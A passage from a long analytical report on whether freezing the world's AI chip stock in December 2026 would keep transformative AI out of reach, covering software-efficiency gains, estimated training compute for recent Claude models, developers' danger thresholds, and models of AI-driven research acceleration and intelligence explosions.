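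The measured gain from better software also depends on the size of the training run used to measure it. Davidson imagines a developer that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the gain is 3.3-fold. But with only 10^25 FLOP, the new methods might do no better than the old ones with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5-fold. The higher figure is better for converting an old requirement, because the chips for the larger run already exist. The lower one is more relevant to the years after a freeze, when runs can hardly grow.

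### OpenAI's falling loss

Nearly all of these measurements cover software from before 2026, and the loss of OpenAI's models appears to have started falling faster that year. Cotra and Denain, in their analysis for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

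Chinchilla's exponents can convert these slopes into growth in effective compute, with the same two guesses for the irreducible loss E as before (0.50 and 0.65). Starting from a loss of 0.90, roughly that of GPT-4o and o3, a fall of 0.022 takes 1.4 to 1.8 times as much effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 takes 25 to 580 times as much. It's impossible to tell from the loss figures alone how much of that growth came from larger runs and how much from better software.

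gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, thinks that larger runs and old research explain most of the change. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had stored up, and then used chips it hadn't been able to use well before. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

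This is plausible because OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, and two missed years of growth at that rate would allow a catch-up run 16 times larger. A run that size would explain most of a 25-fold rise in effective compute without any new software, but much less of a 580-fold rise. How much of the rise came from software therefore depends on the irreducible loss, which only OpenAI can estimate.

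The break could also come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but adds that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort comparisons with GPT-4 but could hardly cause a break in 2026.

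Capability scores show no matching break. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If this is right, the loss figures exaggerate how quickly the capability multiplier has grown.

The cause of software progress matters less for converting the anchors than for forecasting, because the conversion depends on the total improvement between 2020 and December 2026, whether it came steadily or in a rush at the end. That total includes all stored-up research that a developer has used, but not larger runs, which the training ceiling already accounts for. So if OpenAI's 2026 models contain two years of delayed software progress, estimates that end in 2025 are somewhat too low, even if researchers never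 worked any faster.

### The anchors in 2026 software

The next table adjusts each of Cotra's medians for three annual rates of software improvement. The last column gives the rate at which the requirement would equal the 16-bit world ceiling for December 2026, 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP.

| Anchor | 2020 software (FLOP) | 2026 software, threefold a year | 2026 software, sixfold a year | 2026 software, tenfold a year | Annual rate needed to fit |
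|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 | Already fits |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 2.0 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 4.1 × 10^30 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^27 | 5.1 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 4.1 × 10^31 | 6.4 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^28 | 7.5 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^35 | 2.1 × 10^33 | 10^32 | 29 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 1.4 × 10^38 | 2.1 × 10^36 | 10^35 | 91 |

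The adjustment matters most for the short-horizon anchor. With 2020 software, this anchor was 59 times the world ceiling, but it falls below that ceiling if software efficiency doubles each year. If efficiency triples each year, it also falls below the single-developer ceiling of 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP. The long-horizon and evolution anchors stay above the world ceiling at any well-supported rate of software progress.

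Whether the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought the most likely, fits under the world ceiling depends on the rate of software progress. Its median fits only if software improves at least 7.5-fold a year, which lies between the two central estimates from benchmarks, sixfold and ninefold. At threefold a year, the median is about 240 times the ceiling. By Cotra's weights, the anchors whose medians fit under the ceiling total 5% with 2020 software. After six years of progress, they total 25% at threefold a year, 35% at sixfold and 65% at tenfold. These totals ignore the wide distributions around the medians, but the choice of rate clearly matters more than any of the uncertainties in counting chips.

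There are reasons to prefer the lower rates for the longer-horizon anchors. All the measurements come from language models, and much of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment came from choosing better text. The medium-horizon anchor assumes that a model has to act for hours to produce one data point, and better filtering of web pages would do little to reduce the compute this takes. Language-model research probably hasn't greatly reduced the compute needed to rerun evolution either.

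The smallest numbers in the table are also suspect. Ho and colleagues (2024) warn that their trend is not good evidence that developers can train very small models to match much larger ones. At tenfold a year, the lifetime anchor falls to 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of AlphaStar's training run, so developers would have to do exactly that. Even at threefold a year, the anchor falls below what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

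Estimates with a later base year need a smaller correction. The Direct Approach describes 2023 software, so its central requirement of 3 × 10^31 FLOP needs adjusting for only three years of progress. If software improves threefold a year, the requirement falls to 1.1 × 10^30 FLOP, about 6.5 times the world ceiling. If software improves tenfold a year, it falls to 3 × 10^28 FLOP, which is below the ceiling. The requirements based on time horizons already assume the software of early 2026 and hardly change.

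A single multiplier for the whole world also leaves out large differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold while the computation used to train leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. The world's stock of chips in December 2026 is only about seven times as large as the leading developer's, so a company with the best methods could get further on the leading developer's chips than an inefficient company could on all the chips in the world.

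## Checking the estimates against models that already exist

If a model has already been trained with more effective compute than an estimate gives for transformative AI, and the economy still grows at its old pace, the estimate is probably too low. Existing models also show which dangers a freeze in December 2026 would come too late to prevent. Both checks require knowing how much computation recent models took to train. The leading companies usually keep that secret, but Anthropic disclosed part of it on 4 December 2026.

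### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders overestimate how much computation the company uses to train its models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far less. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

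A training run of 10^26 FLOP is small compared with the frozen stock. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, it would occupy about 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 0.06% of the chips that will probably exist in December 2026.

Kaplan makes a stronger claim in his reply to Pachocki, published the same day. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. He argues that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger runs have. But he also calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. If he is right, a freeze would slow developers mainly by limiting their experiments, and the ceiling on training runs would matter much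 less.

Anthropic had mixed incentives. McCandlish used the figure to argue for stricter rules that might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes a deliberate understatement less likely. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a low figure could appeal to investors because it suggests efficiency.

The figure may also leave out some of the compute needed to make distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from the hardware available, suggests in a reply to backslashN that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned from Mythos 5 in this way. A developer starting from nothing would have to train both models.

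### The largest models

McCandlish's statement covers "most" of the models, so the largest ones may be exceptions. Nesov thinks the exceptions are Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. (Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards.) He places Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below 10^26 FLOP.

Before the disclosure, an outside estimate for Mythos was about 10^27 FLOP, based on the hardware a developer could have set aside in late 2025. About 200,000 H100s, training with 8-bit numbers for three months at 40% utilisation, would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an estimate of what Anthropic could have done, which may be more than it did. After the disclosure, Nesov used a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits for Fable 5.0, and guessed that Fable 5.2 is the same model with further training. He expects Anthropic's next and larger model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.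 Anthropic has postponed that model's pretraining by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心.

The table shows how many times larger than each of these runs the 16-bit ceilings for December 2026 are.

| Training run (FLOP) | One site (3.8 × 10^27) | One developer (2.4 × 10^28) | The whole world (1.7 × 10^29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26, the limit for most 2026 Claude models | 38 | 240 | 1,700 |
| 3 × 10^26, Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0 | 13 | 80 | 570 |
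| 10^27, the earlier estimate for Mythos | 3.8 | 24 | 170 |
| 1.5 × 10^27, Nesov's guess for the next model | 2.5 | 16 | 110 |

The third row understates the room left, because the estimate for Mythos assumes 8-bit training and the 8-bit ceilings are twice as high. The developer in the table is OpenAI, and Anthropic had about 70% as many chips at the end of 2025, so Anthropic probably has somewhat less room.

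Developers would therefore not reach the ceiling immediately. Nesov guesses that the next model will take five times as much compute as his figure for Fable 5.0. If later generations also grew fivefold, the model after that would take 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which one developer's chips could still supply. The following model would take 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP, which they could supply only with 8-bit training.

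As a rough estimate, the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured implies that 24 times the computation would make an AI agent's time horizon about four times as long, and 240 times the computation would make it 12 times as long. This assumes no further improvement in software.

### What these models can and cannot do

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

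Before its release, Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. In 30 hours, it turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

Much of this evidence comes from a model whose training may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Opus 4.6 is probably the best example of what a smaller run can achieve. In February, it could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. Nesov guesses that its training took less than 10^26 FLOP. If it took only half that much, the requirements that the earlier section derived from its time horizon would also halve.

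Fable 5.2 still failed nearly 59% of the freelance projects. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them, it scored 49.1%. A company using it for such work would have to check all its output. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 judged that model well below the company's own researchers and engineers.

In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The strongest models aren't public. 机器之心 reports that a model Anthropic was using internally in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

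### Testing the requirement estimates

To compare three of the runs above with Cotra's anchors, the table multiplies each by six years of software progress.

| Training run (FLOP) | Effective compute at threefold a year | At sixfold a year | At tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^28 | 4.7 × 10^30 | 10^32 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^32 |
| 10^27 | 7.3 × 10^29 | 4.7 × 10^31 | 10^33 |

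All nine figures are above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP. Since AI has not yet transformed the economy, that anchor is probably too low. The short-horizon anchor, with a median of 10^31 FLOP, is harder to judge. At threefold growth a year, even the largest run falls short of it by a factor of 14. At sixfold, some runs are above it and some below, and at tenfold all of them exceed it by a factor of ten or more. None of the nine runs reaches the genome or medium-horizon anchor.

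This changes the odds that the frozen stock could support a transformative run. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and we discard every anchor whose median it has passed. At threefold a year, the anchors that fit under the world ceiling then hold 21% of Cotra's remaining weight, down from 25%. Their share falls from 35% to 13% at sixfold, and from 65% to 53% at tenfold. The sixfold result is sensitive to the assumed size of the run, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would not have passed the short-horizon anchor and the share would be 32%.

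These figures probably exaggerate the change. The anchors are wide distributions, so passing a median removes only about half of the probability. The newest models have also been on sale for only a few weeks, and companies need longer to reorganise their work around a new technology. The lack of a transformation is therefore better evidence about the models of early 2026 than about Fable 5.2.

The Direct Approach estimates how much computation a model needs to imitate a scientist. If software efficiency improves threefold a year, 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 8 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 software. That is about a seventh of the corrected requirement for passing as an expert over the length of a typical paper. Yet Fable 5.2 had already solved open problems in physics. A model can evidently do some original science with less computation than the method requires for imitating a scientist,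 which supports Epoch AI's view that the method gives an upper bound.

Curves fitted to benchmark scores do much worse. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending the faster of the two Llama 3.1 slopes to that score gives a requirement of about 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP, eight times the world ceiling for December 2026. If training Fable 5.2 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the curve overestimated the requirement by a factor of several thousand. In 2024, the curve would have implied that a freeze in December 2026 would keep such a model out of reach, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 a month before that date. As with GPT-5, the error came from ignoring improvements in software.

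### Danger thresholds in use

AI developers define danger thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a level called High for cyberattacks, among other risks. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on how fast capabilities are improving.

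| Threshold | What would cross it | Status in late 2026 | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon | Anthropic judges it reached | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP or less |
| CB-2 | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Anthropic judges it not reached | None so far |
| High (cyber) | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting flaws | OpenAI has treated models as reaching it since February 2026 | Undisclosed |
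| AI research | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic expects it may be imminent; Cotra thinks it is already crossed | Undisclosed |

The CB-1 figure is the one Nesov gives for Fable 5.0, applied to the closely related Mythos 5.1. An earlier, smaller model may have crossed the threshold first. For CB-2, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubts such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

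The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI gave this task to GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each. The attacks let a web page read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. GLM 5.3 comes from Z.ai, which has far less computing power than OpenAI, so this capability probably doesn't need one of the largest training runs.

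Whether Anthropic has met the AI-research threshold is disputed. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR examined the company's internal data and found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR considers AI the probable cause of most of this acceleration. The threshold is a doubling, and METR's range includes values both below and above that, so the estimate can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

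Outsiders can't check the evidence properly, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Crossing a warning threshold need not mean that disaster is near. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

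Laws use the size of the training run instead, because regulators can apply a compute threshold before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model passed that threshold in 2024. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP, and most of the 2026 Claude models fall below the two states' threshold.

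McCandlish argues that a trigger of 10^26 FLOP alone misses some capable models and left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended a trigger of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. A freeze could not enforce either limit, because the world's frozen stock of chips could support about 1,700 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, or 17,000 of 10^25.

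### Whether a freeze comes too late

The frozen chip stock is far larger than needed to reach the thresholds that models have already crossed. Even if 20% of the chips failed every year, the world's stock would take about 33 years to fall below the 29,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has to repeat the training if a model's weights are public, as they are for GLM 5.3.

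A freeze could still limit how widely people use these capabilities. Every copy of a model needs chips, so a fixed stock limits how many copies can run at once. That limit would hinder automated attacks on millions of computers more than it would hinder one person seeking help with a weapon, who needs very little chip time.

backslashN sees a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model takes only 10^26 FLOP, a hidden project could train one in a year on about 8,000 H100-equivalents. Another commenter concludes that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers hoped.

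Nesov answers that everything depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need. He supposes the new methods of 2026 make training about three times as efficient. Reproducing Fable 5.0 would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Needing that much computation makes a hidden project harder, but it doesn't help a freeze that leaves 50 million H100-equivalents in use.

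The better defence of a freeze is that transformative AI lies well beyond the thresholds that models have already crossed. CB-2 is a small example of such a gap, since helping a novice make a known weapon is much easier than replacing the experts who could invent a new one. Transformative AI would also need to be competent at far more kinds of work, and current agents still fail at most freelance projects.

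But the gap is closing quickly. If the score on the Remote Labor Index followed a logistic curve, the usual shape for benchmark results, it would rise from 41% to 90% in about ten months at the past year's pace. A freeze would probably slow that pace, because some of the past gain came from additional chips. The projects also include only work that a freelancer can do remotely, which excludes most of the world's jobs, so a score of 90% would not show that AI met the part of Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI that concerns jobs and wages. It would be more worrying under his research-centred reading, since AI research is one of the fields where models already contribute.

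Even if existing models are far less capable than transformative AI, a freeze would keep transformative AI out of reach only if closing that gap took much more computation. One developer could train a model with roughly 24 to 80 times as much computation as the largest existing models used, depending on which estimate for those models is right, even without further improvements in software. The freeze would stop that developer from training transformative AI on the first day only if it required more computation than that.

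## Projecting software progress on a fixed stock of chips

Software improvements have recently made training at least two or three times as efficient each year. But the number of chips available for experiments was also multiplying, so that rate may not continue once experimental compute stops growing. With chips fixed, progress slows in one recent model, where research depends on experiments alone, but accelerates in another, where better AI speeds up research.

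### If experiments set the pace

The first model, by Whitfill and colleagues, relates the algorithmic multiplier, A, to experimental compute, E:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ**

The left-hand side is the speed at which the multiplier rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra chips help. If λ is 1, doubling the chips used for experiments doubles the speed, and if λ is 0.3, doubling them adds only 23%. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If b were 0, software would improve by the same percentage every year on a fixed stock of chips. The higher b is, the faster that percentage falls.

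The model implies that when computing grows steadily, an agent's time horizon grows at a proportional rate, so halving the growth rate of computing halves that of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. They projected that agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

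The paper does not work out what would happen if computing stopped growing. Its proportional rule gives the rate at which software growth eventually settles, which would be zero on a fixed stock of chips. Growth settles within months when computing is growing quickly, but it takes far longer on fixed chips, and software keeps improving in the meantime.

The size of that improvement follows from the equation. Let A equal 1 on the day of the freeze, and let g be its growth rate on that day.

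1. With E constant, the equation becomes dA/dt = g × A^(1−b).
2. By the chain rule, A^b rises at the rate b × A^(b−1) × dA/dt, which is simply b × g.
3. A^b therefore rises in a straight line, as 1 + b × g × t, where t is the number of years since the freeze.
4. This gives **A = (1 + b × g × t)^(1/b)**.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software has improved about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g about 1.25. The table shows the multiplier for three values of b and for steady growth.

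| Years after the freeze | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.3 | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 17 | 34 | 520 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 53 | 180 | 270,000 |
| 20 | 26 | 182 | 1,250 | 70 billion |

Progress slows sharply but never reaches an upper limit, unlike in the fading case in the report's first example, where effective compute approached one. In the tenth year, software still improves by about 10% if b is 1 and about 30% if b is 0.3. The slowdown would be hard to notice during the first year, because estimates of past software progress vary by more than the difference between 2.3 and 3.5.

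Agents' time horizons grow more slowly than effective compute. At the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured, a 13.5-fold gain in effective compute makes the time horizon 3.3 times as long, and a 180-fold gain makes it about 11 times as long. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months, and ten more years at that pace would make it about 140,000 times as long.

### Which value of b to use

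We can estimate only the ratio λ/b from past data, so the choice of b depends on λ. When experimental compute (E) grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times that rate. OpenAI's research compute grew roughly 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as its models' time horizons. Software improved 3.5-fold a year, so λ/b is about 1.05, and b and λ are nearly equal.

A freeze therefore slows software most if experiments have been driving its progress. If doubling the chips doubles the pace of research, b is about 1 and the gain over ten years is 13.5-fold. If extra chips make little difference, researchers must have been finding new ideas almost as easily as before, and the 180-fold gain is more realistic.

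A developer could postpone the slowdown by moving chips to experiments. OpenAI uses about half its compute to serve customers, so stopping could roughly double its research compute. If experimental compute doubled on the day of the freeze, the ten-year gain would rise from 13.5-fold to 26-fold with b and λ both at 1, and from 180-fold to about 315-fold with both at 0.3. Buying chips from other users would have a similar effect.

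Chip failures, by contrast, lower the projected multiplier and can put a limit on it, which the original model doesn't have. If experimental compute shrank by 10% a year, the multiplier would reach 8.7 instead of 13.5 after ten years with b and λ at 1, and it could never exceed about 13. With both at 0.3, it would reach about 120 after ten years, with a limit of about 5,000. So software can improve without limit on a frozen stock only if the chips last or their owners can repair them.

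The model's biggest omission is labour. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits research, which rules out any acceleration from AI researchers. They acknowledge that this assumption is open to dispute, and in an appendix they add human labour as a second input. In that version, a growing research staff would keep software improving at a steady percentage rate even with a fixed stock of chips, though at a lower rate than before.

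### If better AI speeds up research

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on agreements to pause AI development, includes the effect that the first model leaves out. Gan warns that computing would keep growing during a pause, so the later a country broke the agreement, the faster it could catch up. A freeze on chips would prevent that growth.

The model tracks capability from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. An index, F, runs from 0 at the start of this path to 1 at the end:

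**dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(research compute)**

θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The factor 10^F means that research on the same chips is ten times as fast at the end of the path as at the start. The square root means that four times the research compute only doubles the pace. Gan assumes that computing doubles every six months, in which case its square root doubles every year, and sets θ so that the whole path takes 18 months.

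To calculate the effect of a freeze, we can measure the work in months of research at the starting level of computing. With growing chips, research t months along the path goes 2^(t/12) times as fast as at the start. Over 18 months, this adds up to

**(2^1.5 − 1) / (ln 2 / 12) ≈ 31.7 months**

If the stock of chips is frozen, each month counts as only one month, so the path takes about 32 months instead of 18. Progress still accelerates, with the first half of the index taking 24 months and the second half less than eight.

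The assumed tenfold gain in research productivity does not affect the total of 32 months, because Gan sets θ to make the original path take 18 months. A different gain would only change how much of the time falls near the end. The total depends on the length of the original path, the growth rate of computing and the assumption that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing. If the pace rose in direct proportion to computing, the frozen path would take about 61 months.

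The length of the original path matters even more. Gan also considers a slower case of 36 months, which grows to 121 months, about ten years, under the same calculation. A freeze adds more delay to a longer path because the developer misses more doublings of computing. Both original lengths are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the numbers as an illustration.

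In Gan's scenario, the developer uses half its chips for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If it stopped serving customers and moved those chips to capabilities research, the path with a frozen stock of chips would take 23 months, still five months longer than with a growing stock.

The 32 months might start later than December 2026. In September, Anthropic judged its Mythos 5.1 model to be well below the company's engineers, so the first milestone on Gan's path may still have been some way off. A freeze would also slow progress towards that milestone, and the 32 months don't include that delay.

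### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

The two models differ mainly in how much they assume AI labour can do without more chips for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, or how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra chips, just as extra drivers are useless without extra taxis. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of chips, for instance by designing better experiments and testing ideas on smaller models.

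The next table shows how much total research effort would grow if AI multiplied the supply of research labour while experimental compute stayed fixed. It assumes that compute initially contributes 45% of research effort and labour 55%.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 13 | No limit |
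| 2.58 | 5.1 | 41 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by using far more chips per researcher. The companies did so, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

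Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, based on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Chips became cheaper, but those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 0. So, depending on the version, the same data imply either that labour can easily replace compute or that it can't replace it at all.

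One reason to prefer the second version is that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were right. The first version, however, uses better data. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction wouldn't change the result, but a shift in it over time could. The assumption also conflicts with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

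A freeze would change the second version in one respect, because near-frontier experiments would stop needing more and more chip time. They have needed more because frontier models kept growing. Once training runs stopped growing, a company could run the same number of experiments every year. If σ is 0, research effort would then stay constant, however much AI labour the company had. This matches the first model with E held constant, so the table of multipliers would apply. A company could run more experiments by keeping its final models smaller, or by getting better at predicting from small tests what would work in large ones.

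### When progress would feed on itself

The worst case for a freeze would be a software-only intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves the software behind AI and progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of chips is fixed.

Whitfill and Wu worked out when this can happen once AI can replace human researchers completely. More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of the AI, so research labour grows along with A. In the notation used above, the conditions are:

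- If σ is above 1, λ has to be greater than b.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour's share of λ has to be greater than b.
- If σ is below 1, b has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

The debate therefore centres on the ratio λ/b, which researchers often call r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research, all of which satisfy the first condition. But if σ is 1 and labour provides 55% of research input, r must exceed 1.8, which is near the top of that range. The rough calculation above gave only 1.05, but it treated compute as the sole input. Companies probably increased their research staff more slowly than their computing,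 so including labour would raise the estimate.

AI labour can speed up progress considerably without causing an explosion. Suppose σ is 1, labour provides 55% of the input, and AI can already do all the work of researchers. If b and λ are equal, the feedback has the same effect as reducing b by 55%. The ten-year gain on frozen chips then rises from 13.5-fold to 67-fold for b = 1, and from 180-fold to about 1,500-fold for b = 0.3. Software progress still slows each year, but by much less than it would without AI labour.

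In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used recent data to test for a self-sustaining acceleration. They calculated that it would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point had added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, research would become 5.6 times as productive at 9% a point and 16 times as productive at 15%.

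By this estimate, progress would slow if computing power stopped growing. But Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation tentative and find that the return on each point has been rising lately, so AI research could soon pass the threshold. They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might quickly get better at improving its own training but improve much more slowly at most economically valuable work. In that case, even an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not immediately produce transformative AI in the sense of AI that does most jobs.

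Some theoretical work doesn't apply to a freeze. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, only examines when AI can replace human thinking in research. Its model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments could stop an intelligence explosion.

### The evidence from Anthropic

The closest thing to a real test is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR employees worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews.

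Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

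METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If AI labour did, it can at least partly replace compute.

But AI researchers at Anthropic had more chips to work with every month. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The assessment therefore shows what extra labour does while compute is growing quickly, and a freeze would end that growth.

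Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a related objection. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, where software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, accounting for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. AI may deserve credit for those chips too, because its help made them worth buying, but under a freeze they wouldn't exist.

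### How much labour it took

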